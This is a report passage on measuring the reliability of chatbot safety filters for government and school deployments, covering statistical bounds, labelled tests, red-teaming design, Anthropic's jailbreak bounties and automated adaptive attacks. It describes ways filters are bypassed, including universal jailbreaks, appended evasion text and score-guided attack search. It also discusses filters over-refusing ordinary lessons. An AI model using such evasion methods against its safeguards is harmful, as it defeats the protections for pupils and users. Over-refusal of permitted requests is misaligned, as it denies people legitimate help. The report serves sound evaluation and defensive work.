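Engineers faced the same problem when software began to control airliners, for which regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be extraordinarily rare. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that an observer with no strong prior opinion should give a system that has run for a given time without failing only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

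The same reasoning applies to attempts instead of hours. If an observer starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and then sees n attempts fail, the chance they should assign to the next m attempts all failing is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 508 failures, the chance that another 508 attempts will all fail is about 50%. The chance that all of the roughly 19,000 attempts in a million questions will fail is about 2.6%.

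In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours takes at least something like a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on a single machine. They also argued that engineers can't avoid this testing by combining several versions of a program and multiplying their small failure probabilities. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, and establishing that would take just as much testing.

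*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, brought the argument to a wider audience by applying it to driverless cars. It started from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

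A chatbot that explains childcare benefits can be less reliable than an aircraft. To show that no more than one bypass attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the government would need about 30,000 failed attempts. At the rate of attempts seen in the pilots, that would take about 1.6 million questions, far more than a pilot with 10,000 users could collect, though a national service could. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a low-risk tool in stages and publishing the count at each stage, but not for treating the first stage as proof of reliability.

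The main reply to these pessimistic results is that nobody begins from total ignorance. A team that has built a filter carefully and tested it in other ways has grounds for confidence before the pilot starts. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop et al., 2011) develops *conservative Bayesian inference*, a way to use those grounds without exaggerating them. Bayesian statistics normally requires a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can honestly supply. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it.

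For example, the team might be 90% confident before the pilot that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 (0.1%) succeeds, and specify nothing else about the rate. To test whether the rate is below 0.5%, the method makes two pessimistic assumptions. It places the whole 90% at a rate of exactly 0.1%, and the remaining 10% just above 0.5%, the range's lower limit if the claim is false, where a pilot with no successes is most likely. At a rate of 0.1%, 508 attempts would all fail about 60% of the time. Just above 0.5%, they would all fail about 8% of the time. Weighting these probabilities by 90% and 10% gives a confidence of about 99% that the rate is below 0.5%.

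The same calculation gives about 94% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%. Without the prior belief, 508 attempts with no successes would support that claim with only 64% confidence. But confidence in the team's original target of 0.1% stays at 90%, because the remaining 10% of the prior probability could be on rates just above the target, and 508 attempts can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from a slightly higher one.

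Conservative Bayesian inference therefore helps a team that has good evidence from elsewhere, and most of the resulting confidence comes from that evidence. Someone has to justify the 90% with more than a feeling that the developers are competent. The method supports much stronger conclusions when its users have reason to believe that a program may contain no faults, because such a program would never fail. GOV.UK Chat's developers can't use that argument because they accept that it can fail. The calculation also still assumes that attempts are independent, that the success rate is fixed and that somebody notices every success.

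### Getting more from failed attempts

Counting failed attacks treats them all alike, although some may have come close to succeeding. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may produce a harmful answer on the fiftieth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

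A request's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most requests, and much of the danger comes from the few for which it is largest. The researchers found that the largest elicitation probability grows in a regular pattern as the number of requests increases. To predict it for larger numbers of requests, they convert each probability p from a small test into a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, and extend the line.

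Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 requests, the most dangerous 1% each have a success rate of at least 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) per attempt, and the most dangerous 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). From the worst request in 100 to the worst in 1,000, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 would succeed about 1 time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 60. A test in which every attempt failed can therefore provide evidence that one of the next 100,000 requests will succeed fairly often.

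To check the method, the researchers had a language model write many requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For the single most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the worse error because they give a developer false confidence.

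A factor of ten is a wide margin for a public agency, but the approach suits the GOV.UK Chat data quite well. The team could send each of the 508 failed attempts through the current system 1,000 times and record how often an inappropriate answer got past all the checks. If the system's settings make it give the same response every time, the team would need the model's underlying probabilities instead. The 19,000 attempts in a million questions are about 38 times as many as the 508, an increase well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested.

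Their forecasts assume that future requests resemble the ones in the test and that attackers do not adapt. A forecast from the 508 attempts would therefore apply only to users like those in the pilots, and would miss any method those users had not thought of. Replaying the attempts would still be useful. If one of them succeeded in three of 1,000 replays, the team would know which wording to study and could fix the weakness before a user found it by chance.

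## Testing filters on labelled examples

Testers can measure a filter's errors by running it on messages whose correct classification they have already settled and counting how often it disagrees with them. This also gives the filter's miss rate, which usage logs and counts of failed attacks can't provide because nobody knows how many harmful messages the filter should have caught in those cases.

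Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* tells customers of this filtering service to do their own testing in all cases, and lists school products among its uses. The service rates the severity of text in four categories of harm as 0, 2, 4 or 6, from safe to high. According to Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy", because performance depends on the customer's data and purpose. Microsoft expects customers to measure false positives and false negatives in their own setting before a large rollout. The published accounts of the EdChat trial don't mention such a test.

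### Building the test

A school system first has to write down what the filter should block and allow. Microsoft's categories aren't enough for this, since a school may want pupils to read about extermination camps but not to read text that praises them. Some messages, such as a pupil's disclosure that she has been cutting herself, need a supportive answer and an alert instead of a block.

The testers then collect examples, including harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. They might pair a request for ways to hide an eating disorder with a health-class question about the signs of one. Real messages are especially useful because adults don't write like fourteen-year-olds. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. They labelled 99,800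 messages by hand and used them to check four language models that could help search the rest. They found many unsafe messages that Roblox's moderation had let through, including grooming, bullying and self-harm. A department could sample its chatbot's log in the same way, as long as it included messages the filter had not blocked.

Several people should label each message independently, because their disagreements show where the rules are unclear. Raw agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. If two teachers each mark 10% of messages as harmful, they would agree on 82% of all messages by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible. If the teachers actually agree on 90% of messages, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. They should probably discuss the rules before labelling any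 more.

The filter must be tested at the settings pupils will face. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives "you are an idiot" as an example of harmful text that the service correctly rejects at severity 2, or low. But the default filter setting lets low-severity text through, so the sentence would pass. When the filter is a general language model, small changes to its instructions can also change its results. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked models to answer A for harmful text and B for harmless text, then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 comparisons, the swap reversed which kind of error the model leaned towards.

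Finally, the testers report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately for each category, language and age group, because a single average can hide a serious weakness. If 95% of the harmful test messages are in English and the rest are in Vietnamese, a filter that misses 2% of the English messages and 40% of the Vietnamese ones has an overall miss rate of only 3.9%.

Each rate also needs a confidence interval. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 examples per category. That is enough to expose a bad filter but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. If a filter misses 5 of 50 harmful messages, its miss rate on similar messages could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. With 50 misses in 500, the range narrows to 8% to 13%.

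### How many alerts are real

When harm is rare, a filter with low error rates can still produce mostly false alerts. EdChat had roughly 90,500 student interactions in its first full year. If 0.5% of them, about 453, were harmful, a filter that catches 95% of harmful interactions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 430 and miss 23. It would also raise about 900 false alarms, so only about a third of its 1,330 alerts would be correct.

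The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of interactions that are harmful, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false alarm rate. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% hardly changes the result, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make about 83% of alerts real.

The 1,330 alerts come to about two per week at each of the 16 pilot schools. A principal could read them all, but most would concern biology homework or a violent novel, and after a few months she might start to skim. The problem is worse for the rarest dangers. If only one interaction in 2,000 involved an immediate threat to someone's life, a filter with the same error rates would produce about 43 real alerts and 905 false ones, so staff would need to read about 22 alerts to find each real one.

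A department therefore needs to estimate the workload before turning on notifications. It might send possible threats to life straight to a trained person and report swearing in a weekly summary. It should also remind staff that the 23 missed interactions produce no alert.

Testers usually include far more harmful messages than a school would receive, which can make a filter's alerts look more reliable than they would be in use. On a test set that is half harmful, 99% of this filter's alerts would be real. A supplier could truthfully advertise that figure to a school even though two in three alerts there would be false.

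### What independent comparisons found

Hu tested ten openly available models on about 1,400 English examples from seven public test sets, roughly half of them harmful. Six of the models were general-purpose language models used as filters. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85% of the harmless examples, including a sentence from someone relieved to have come out to their parents. Another, OLMo-2-7B, flagged only 10% of the harmless examples but missed 54% of the harmful ones, including the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". The other four were purpose-built filters, which Hu tested on six of the sets. They raised fewer false alarms on average, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful examples and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

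Public test sets may not resemble the failures that occur in practice. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved, and wrote a corrected version of each. Microsoft's service, with its detector for bypass attempts switched on, flagged 33 of the harmful conversations and one corrected version. OpenAI's moderation service flagged eight harmful conversations and no corrected ones. LLM Guard, an open filter, flagged 52 harmful conversations but also 35 corrected ones, a false positive rate of 51%. The paper lists this rate as 40%, which is the share of LLM Guard's alerts that were wrong.

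The researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing. They warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. More than a third of the incidents they reviewed involved false information, which ordinary content filters are not built to detect. Even so, the result suggests that a filter with few false alarms may miss a great deal.

Filters did even worse on young people's conversations. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 2,921 short exchanges, of which 797 were real chats from 15 people aged 13 to 21 and the rest were generated by language models. Each filter applied its own definitions of harm. OpenAI's service caught 4.6% of the risky exchanges, Llama Guard 3 caught 8%, Google's Perspective caught 23%, and two open filters, WildGuard and Aegis, caught 35% and 45%.

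These results partly reflect a difference in definitions. Yu and colleagues count emotional overreliance and some relationship advice as risks, which most of the filters were not designed to catch. Their own filter, which they trained on similar exchanges, caught 89%, but judging from its published scores, it also flagged about 21% of the safe exchanges. At those rates, a school system with EdChat's 90,500 interactions, 0.5% of them harmful, would get nearly 19,000 false alarms while finding about 400 harmful interactions.

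*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters against rules from official policies in eight fields. The education rules cover cheating, biased material, student privacy and unsafe classroom interactions. Microsoft's service caught 1.8% of the violations, Amazon's Bedrock 44%, and a version of IBM's Granite Guardian 84%. Microsoft's four categories don't include cheating or privacy, so its score reflects what the service covers more than how well it recognises violence or hate. A school using Microsoft's service would need another way to enforce those rules. Virtue AI, one of the organisations behind the study, sells guardrails.

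The miss rates of four filters show how much depends on the test:

| Filter | Public test sets | Documented incidents | Young people's chats | Education rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.5% | not tested | 92% | 81% |
| WildGuard | not reported | not tested | 65% | 35% |
| Microsoft | not tested | 51% | not tested | 98% |
| OpenAI | not tested | 88% | 95% | 96–98% |

A filter's accuracy can also vary by language. *Lost in Localization* (2025) compared filters in several languages, including Malay, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the catch rate with the share of alerts that are correct. On hateful text, Perspective scored 29.7 in one language and 6.4 in another. Even a good score in English may not hold in a particular place. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwan, notes that researchers usually test by language rather than by locale. An Australian department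 would want examples of local slang and insults, including those aimed at Aboriginal pupils.

No test can choose a filter by itself, since someone must still decide how bad each kind of error is. Hu expresses the cost of a filter as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where FA is the false alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. Compare OLMo with Qwen2.5-32B, which flagged 18.6% of harmless examples and missed 8.7% of harmful ones. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, OLMo has the lower cost unless a miss is at least 39 times as bad as a false alarm. A school might accept OLMo's errors for swearing, but hardly for messages about suicide. It would need different thresholds, or different filters, for the two.

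### Where the method breaks down

A filter may do well on a public test because its developers trained it on the same examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them newly written. The top scorer classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Training on the public prompts may explain only part of these drops, because the new prompts were also of a different kind, and many were disguised as research or business requests.

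*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an outside filter got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, then caught none of the harmful examples in a set of 200 that it had not seen. That set came from JailbreakBench, which Young counts among the public sources, so developers could train a filter on it, and it would then no longer test that filter on unfamiliar examples. An agency should therefore withhold some of its examples from the public and from its own developers, who might otherwise adjust the filter until it passes.

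Labelling thousands of messages is slow and can be distressing, so testers often give the work to a language model. Microsoft offers an evaluation tool in which one GPT-4o model generates adversarial test data and another labels the results. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) introduces a child-safety filter trained to reproduce the judgments of a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The filter gave exactly the same rating as the larger model about 80% of the time. But if the larger model is wrong about what upsets a ten-year-old, a filter that matches its ratings perfectly will be wrong too.

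When harmful answers are rare, even small grading errors can greatly distort the count of them. Suppose an automated grader checks 10,000 chatbot answers, 50 of them harmful, and misgrades 2% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones. It will mark 248 answers as harmful, about five times the true number, and 199 of those will be harmless. People should check a random sample of the grader's decisions, including answers it marked as safe.

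Tests of single messages can't detect some harms. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) points out that many child-safety tests look for explicit content and may miss answers that harm a young person's development without containing anything prohibited. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares the categories that existing systems use and finds that most concern the model's output rather than the child's state. A chatbot could give a lonely pupil a hundred kind, harmless replies while becoming the only one he confides in. To detect that, testers would have to label whole conversations, perhaps ones spanning several weeks.

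*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 1,331 reported incidents involving AI and children. It calls model tests necessary but finds that tests alone can't anticipate the most frequently documented harms. Some of the harm affected children who had never used the system, so no filter on their messages could have prevented it.

Fixed tests are least reliable for predicting how a filter will perform against people who adapt. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that five leading filters had all caught, then added text designed to get them past the filters. On the education examples, the altered versions got past one Granite Guardian model 99.7% of the time and past WildGuard 27% of the time. Both filters had caught every original example, so their scores on those examples could not have revealed this difference. Measuring robustness requires adaptive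 testing, in which people revise their attacks in response to the filter.

### Why the tests are still worth running

Miss rates for the same filter range from 35% to 92%, mainly because tests use different messages and different rules. Labelled tests therefore can't give an agency one number for how safe its chatbot is, but they can still be useful if the agency chooses messages and rules that match its own use.

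The sceptic's case is weakest for false alarms, because a pupil with a question about contraception isn't trying to get past the filter. A fixed set of ordinary questions therefore represents her fairly well. The teachers who complained that EdChat's filters interfered with history and health lessons could supply several hundred such questions from their lesson plans. If the filter blocked 24 of 300, the false alarm rate for questions like these would be 8%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 12%. At 8%, the filter would block about 1,300 of EdChat's history, health and civics interactions a year.

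Excessive blocking can interrupt a lesson, and *CR4T* (2026) warns that refusals may also discourage adolescents from seeking help. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes filters that reject harmless text because it superficially resembles harmful text, and calls this an underexplored failure. A message from a pupil worried about a suicidal friend is likely to look much like one from a suicidal pupil. The test should include many examples of both, each labelled with the right response.

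A school system can build a test with a modest amount of staff time. Four categories in three languages for two age groups give 24 combinations. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples for each, the department needs 2,400 messages. If three people each spend half a minute on every message, labelling takes 60 hours in total, plus the time to write or find the messages. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) describes a test that GovTech researchers built by hand after studying a chatbot in a middle school. They found that six language models differed widely in how well they refused unsuitable questions from children. A department could start with their examples and add its own.

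Rerunning a test takes little effort, so it is useful for catching regressions, which are faults that a change introduces into something that used to work. Suppose that, on a test of 1,200 harmful messages, an updated filter misses 30 that the old version caught and catches 5 that the old one missed. If the update had made no real difference, the 35 changed results should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 updates. Comparing the results message by message therefore exposes a regression that could look like noise in the overall miss rate, which would rise by only about two percentage points. The staff can then read the 30 messages and see what they have in common.

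Microsoft advises customers who find errors to check them against its definitions, adjust the severity threshold, and add custom categories or lists of blocked terms. If that fails, it advises them to send the examples to its support team. Each of these fixes can cause new errors. For example, banning a word to stop an insult may also block a novel on the Year 10 reading list. The department will discover this sooner if its test includes that novel.

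## Red teaming and adversarial testing

Red teaming lets testers change their approach after each refusal, which a labelled test does not. It is the most direct evidence of robustness an agency can get, but its value depends on choices the organisers make before testing begins.

### Designing the exercise

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise first choose a threat actor, the kind of person the safeguards should stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise for the developer of a powerful AI model, in which the threat actor is a novice who wants to cause large-scale harm but has little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. A school system might choose a sixteen-year-old with no technical training, a free weekend and friends who share any methods that work.

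People who know the threat list the harmful requests that a given type of user would make. For a school chatbot, the list might contain twenty requests, including ones for degrading sexual text about an invented classmate and for help hiding self-harm. Adults have to play the pupil, because a department can't ask children to write such things.

Testers need at least as much access as the threat actor would have. Clymer and colleagues let testers word requests however they like, make them in any order, search the internet, use other AI models and read whatever the developer plans to publish about its safeguards. In a cautious exercise for GOV.UK Chat, half of the testers could also see the private prompts, to find out how much damage a leak would do.

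Testers also need an incentive to find failures. In the same design, contractors get a wage plus a bonus that rises with what they extract from the system, while members of the public are paid only for results. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer. If a supplier tests its school chatbot with its own staff a week before it hopes to sign a contract, those staff have an incentive not to find problems.

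Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards). This scale works for technical instructions but less well for insults, because a clumsy paragraph about a classmate can hurt her as much as a polished one. A school system could ask its safeguarding staff to write the criteria and grade the answers, without telling them which tester or filter version each answer came from.

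### Hours, skill and incentive

Unless a red-teaming report includes the hours spent on testing, readers can't tell whether "nobody bypassed the filters" means that a team tried for a year or that three colleagues gave up after a morning.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid outsiders to attack the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the latest round the outsiders found one serious weakness in an estimated 1,736 hours. If weaknesses turned up at a steady rate, ten people attacking the same filters for one eight-hour day would have found nothing about 95% of the time. The person who found the weakness needed 30 hours, so a one-day exercise would probably have missed it.

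The rule of three applies to hours as well as attempts. If a team tests for 80 hours without a success, it can rule out only rates higher than about one success in 27 hours, and a few pupils could together spend 27 hours trying over a long weekend.

Red-teaming hours are not equal across testers. Someone who has jailbroken ten chatbots will get more done in an hour than a civil servant who has never tried, and a $15,000 prize will probably keep people working longer than a certificate would.

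### The safeguard evasion cost curve

Clymer and colleagues propose a more informative result, the *safeguard evasion cost curve*. For each tester, it plots the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. The table gives invented results for a school chatbot, with twenty requests and ten hours per tester. Three testers recently left school, and the fourth is a contractor who attacks chatbots professionally.

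| Requests fulfilled after | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School leaver A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| School leaver B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| School leaver C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contractor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 17 | 19 |

Together the testers fulfilled 25 of 80 requests, or 31%, but this average doesn't represent any one tester's results. The contractor fulfilled two requests in the first two hours and fifteen in the next three, or one every twelve minutes. He had probably found a method that works on most requests, which researchers call a universal jailbreak. The school leavers' curves are a better guide to what ordinary pupils can do, but only until pupils learn the contractor's method, when they would succeed at his faster rate.

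The time also matters because adults may step in. If an alert brings a teacher within an hour during the school day, the four testers have only two answers in total by then. On a Friday night, the ten-hour column is more relevant.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main exercise, the organisers tell testers when the system would have banned them and add the delay that a ban would have caused. A separate team measures that delay by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. A school system could handle alerts similarly, by letting testers continue and recording when each alert would have reached an adult.

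The curve also shows how much the safeguards slow someone down. If a person can put Q requests per hour to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q hours. Safeguards increase this to

r/Q + E(r)

where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. At 30 requests an hour, the contractor's first 17 answers would take 34 minutes without safeguards. With them, he needs about five and a half hours, roughly ten times as long. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, explains that measurements like these let a developer set thresholds for release.

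This kind of reasoning can favour a modest filter. A boy who wants a cruel paragraph about a classmate can write one himself in five minutes, so a filter that takes him an hour to get past makes the chatbot useless for that purpose. But the delay won't deter a pupil who enjoys beating the filter, and a distressed pupil may be looking for information she couldn't produce herself. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm. For requests like the distressed pupil's, a school should look mainly at how long testers took to get their first answer.

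### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has published detailed results from several rounds of testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, for which the company chose 405 people from 800 applicants. About 183 took an active part, trying to get the system to answer ten questions about weapons. They received a description of the system's design and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. A language model compared each answer with a list of expected details, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. The researchers estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours in total, plausibly between 3,200 and 7,400.

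None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard, but none contained more than five answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is a strong result against the threat Anthropic had in mind, a novice who needs reliable answers to a long series of questions. It would look much worse to a school, which might count as a failure each of the more than 30 reports with a passing answer to the easiest question.

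Some of these successful attacks may overstate the danger. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points without being very useful. Another reported attack seemed to get every question answered, but only because of a fault in how the company had connected the system's parts, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter flagged an answer. A test of the filter alone would not have found this fault.

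The filters in the first round were also too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The company later tested a version of the same design that refused only 0.073%. This time testers found 13 serious weaknesses, meaning methods that got answers to more than five of eight target questions. Four of these methods got answers to all eight at half detail, and took an average of 27 hours to find. An agency reading about a successful exercise should therefore check whether the testers faced the same filter settings that users will.

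Anthropic then changed the design. One filter now judges each answer together with the question that led to it, and later versions add a cheaper first check to save computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report these results:

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
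| Combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Combined filter in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but the last system's rate is based on a single discovery. Even if every attempt were independent, and the first and last systems were equally strong, the last would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and prizes along the way. The gain in usability is clearer, since all four systems refused only a tiny fraction as much ordinary traffic as the first prototype.

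The two-stage system is the best example of how a clean test result can mislead. Bounty participants found no single method that got the system to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. An agency that had seen only the bounty results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether such jailbreaks existed.

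### How long experts take

AISI has its own specialists try to break safeguards and records how long they take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. The specialists broke one leading system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new method. Both tests used requests about biological misuse.

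Protection against harmful requests outside biology has improved much more slowly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. He also reports that recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours to break. Developers have built special protection against biological weapons, but pupils are far more likely to ask for sexual insults or extreme diets. An education department that chooses a model for its developer's impressive red-team results may get protection against the wrong requests.

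A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on who is attacking. It is most informative when the same team attacks two systems, as AISI's team did. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its specialists to develop a similar attack. But that extra time protects a system only while novices have to develop the attack themselves, and the ten-minute result shows how quickly someone can use a published weakness.

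In May 2026, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft, which supplies EdChat's filters. The collaboration includes safeguard testing, but it concerns frontier AI, the most advanced models. South Australia shouldn't assume that anyone involved will test the settings its pupils use.

### Automated attacks

Software can make far more attempts than people can. In automated adversarial testing, a program writes the attacks, often with the help of a language model, sends them to the chatbot and grades the replies. An agency could make 1,000 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests overnight, which would cost £500 at a penny per attempt. Some of Anthropic's human testers presumably used software too, since the 198,000 attempts on the final version average about 114 per hour.

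The success rate of an automated attack depends on how many times it tries each request. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests. Five of them get past the filter once in 100 attempts on average, and the other 95 once in 100,000. With one attempt per request, about 0.05% of the requests should succeed. With 100 attempts the figure rises to 3.3%, and with 10,000 it rises to 14%. All three figures describe the same system, so a supplier that quotes a success rate should also give the number of attempts per request.

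A test needs varied attacks as well as many of them, because a filter that recognises one attack will also block ten thousand copies of it. In adaptive testing, a program keeps the attempts that came closest to getting past the filter, varies them and tries again. It needs feedback to judge which attempts came closest. An EdChat user sees only an answer or a block, but a tester who also sees the filter's score can tell which of two blocked attempts came closer. Testing with the score should find weaknesses faster and gives a more cautious estimate of robustness.

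Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test with a fixed set of 5,681 attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons. They had kept the attack methods out of the filters' training data. A Claude model blocked 14% of the attempts with only its trained refusals and 95% with improved filters. This is good evidence that the filters add a lot of protection. But because the attacks were fixed, the remaining 5% is not an estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

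Replaying old attacks against a new filter has the same weakness. When the researchers replayed a sample of prompts from the first bounty, their improved filters let fewer through than the filters the testers had faced. They caution that the comparison may not be fully representative, because nobody had designed those attacks to beat the improved filters.

Old attacks are still useful for quick checks if the developer hasn't trained the filter on them. Cunningham and colleagues built a test of about 7,000 exchanges from their red teaming, leaving out exchanges from anyone who had contributed training data. This is stricter than setting aside messages at random, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

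Automated red teaming still needs people to check the grader's decisions, and they may also think of attacks that the program's developers did not.

### What GOV.UK Chat's developers disclosed

The Government Digital Service said in its May 2026 post about GOV.UK Chat's development that it red teamed the system with AISI and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. They tested the system's safety and resilience, and red teams also advised on the filters for questions and answers.

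AISI's involvement is a good sign, since its specialists have broken systems with far larger safety budgets. But the post doesn't give the number of testers, the hours they spent, the requests they tried or the results. It also leaves out whether they attacked the version the public now uses.

Given AISI's record, its testers may well have succeeded at least once. If so, the time they needed would be more informative than the 508 failed attempts in the pilots by people with no known training or reward. The Government Digital Service could publish a useful summary without helping attackers, for example that six testers spent 120 hours on 30 requests, got the chatbot to fulfill four, and needed nine hours for the first. Secrecy is hard to justify for a chatbot that explains childcare benefits, since Anthropic publishes comparable figures for filters that block help with weapons of mass destruction.

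### Choosing the attackers

Red teaming results depend as much on the team as on the system, as the experts who beat Anthropic's two-stage filters showed. One remedy is to have two teams work separately and compare what they find. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses, the other finds six, and two of these are the same. The first team found two of the second team's six, which suggests that it found about a third of all the weaknesses. The total would then be about 24 (8 × 6 / 2), of which the teams have found only 12. If five had been the same, the estimate would be about ten, and the teams would have found nine of them. Both teams are likely to find the easy weaknesses, so the true total is probably higher than this estimate.

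An agency could also run an exercise for show by inviting friendly testers for an afternoon, setting a success criterion that nobody is likely to meet, and announcing the result only if it is good. Publishing the plan beforehand makes this much harder. The plan should name the threat actor, the types of request, the hours, the pay and the success criterion, and should state which result would delay the release. Anthropic's exercises deserve some caution here because the company chose the questions, set the criterion and sells the product. It did disclose, though only in a footnote, that outside experts had beaten the two-stage system.

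The most important objection for schools is that a bored pupil is very different from the attackers who worry Anthropic. He is less skilled than a bounty hunter, which makes a school's task easier, but he needs only one humiliating paragraph from the chatbot, not the dozens of correct answers a weapon requires. That paragraph can spread through a year group within hours, and filters trained to recognise weapons questions may do nothing to stop it.

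The department should therefore recruit testers who resemble its users, such as recent school leavers, youth workers, and people who speak the languages that pupils use at home. It could add one or two professional testers to represent pupils who find a way around the filters online. Twelve people working ten hours each at $60 an hour would cost $7,200, plus prizes and grading, which is a small sum for a system that serves every public secondary school in a state.

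### Red teaming beside ordinary use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has compared red teaming with ordinary use in a pilot called ARIA. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three kinds of test: fixed prompts to confirm what a system can do, red teaming to stress it, and field testing to learn how people normally use it. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

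The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A television guide had to avoid revealing plot twists, which stood for private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect the user's diet, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing facts. NIST told red teamers to make the applications break these rules and told field testers to get the information they needed. Annotators then judged whether each application had released something prohibited or withheld something permitted, so the scores combine misses and false alarms.

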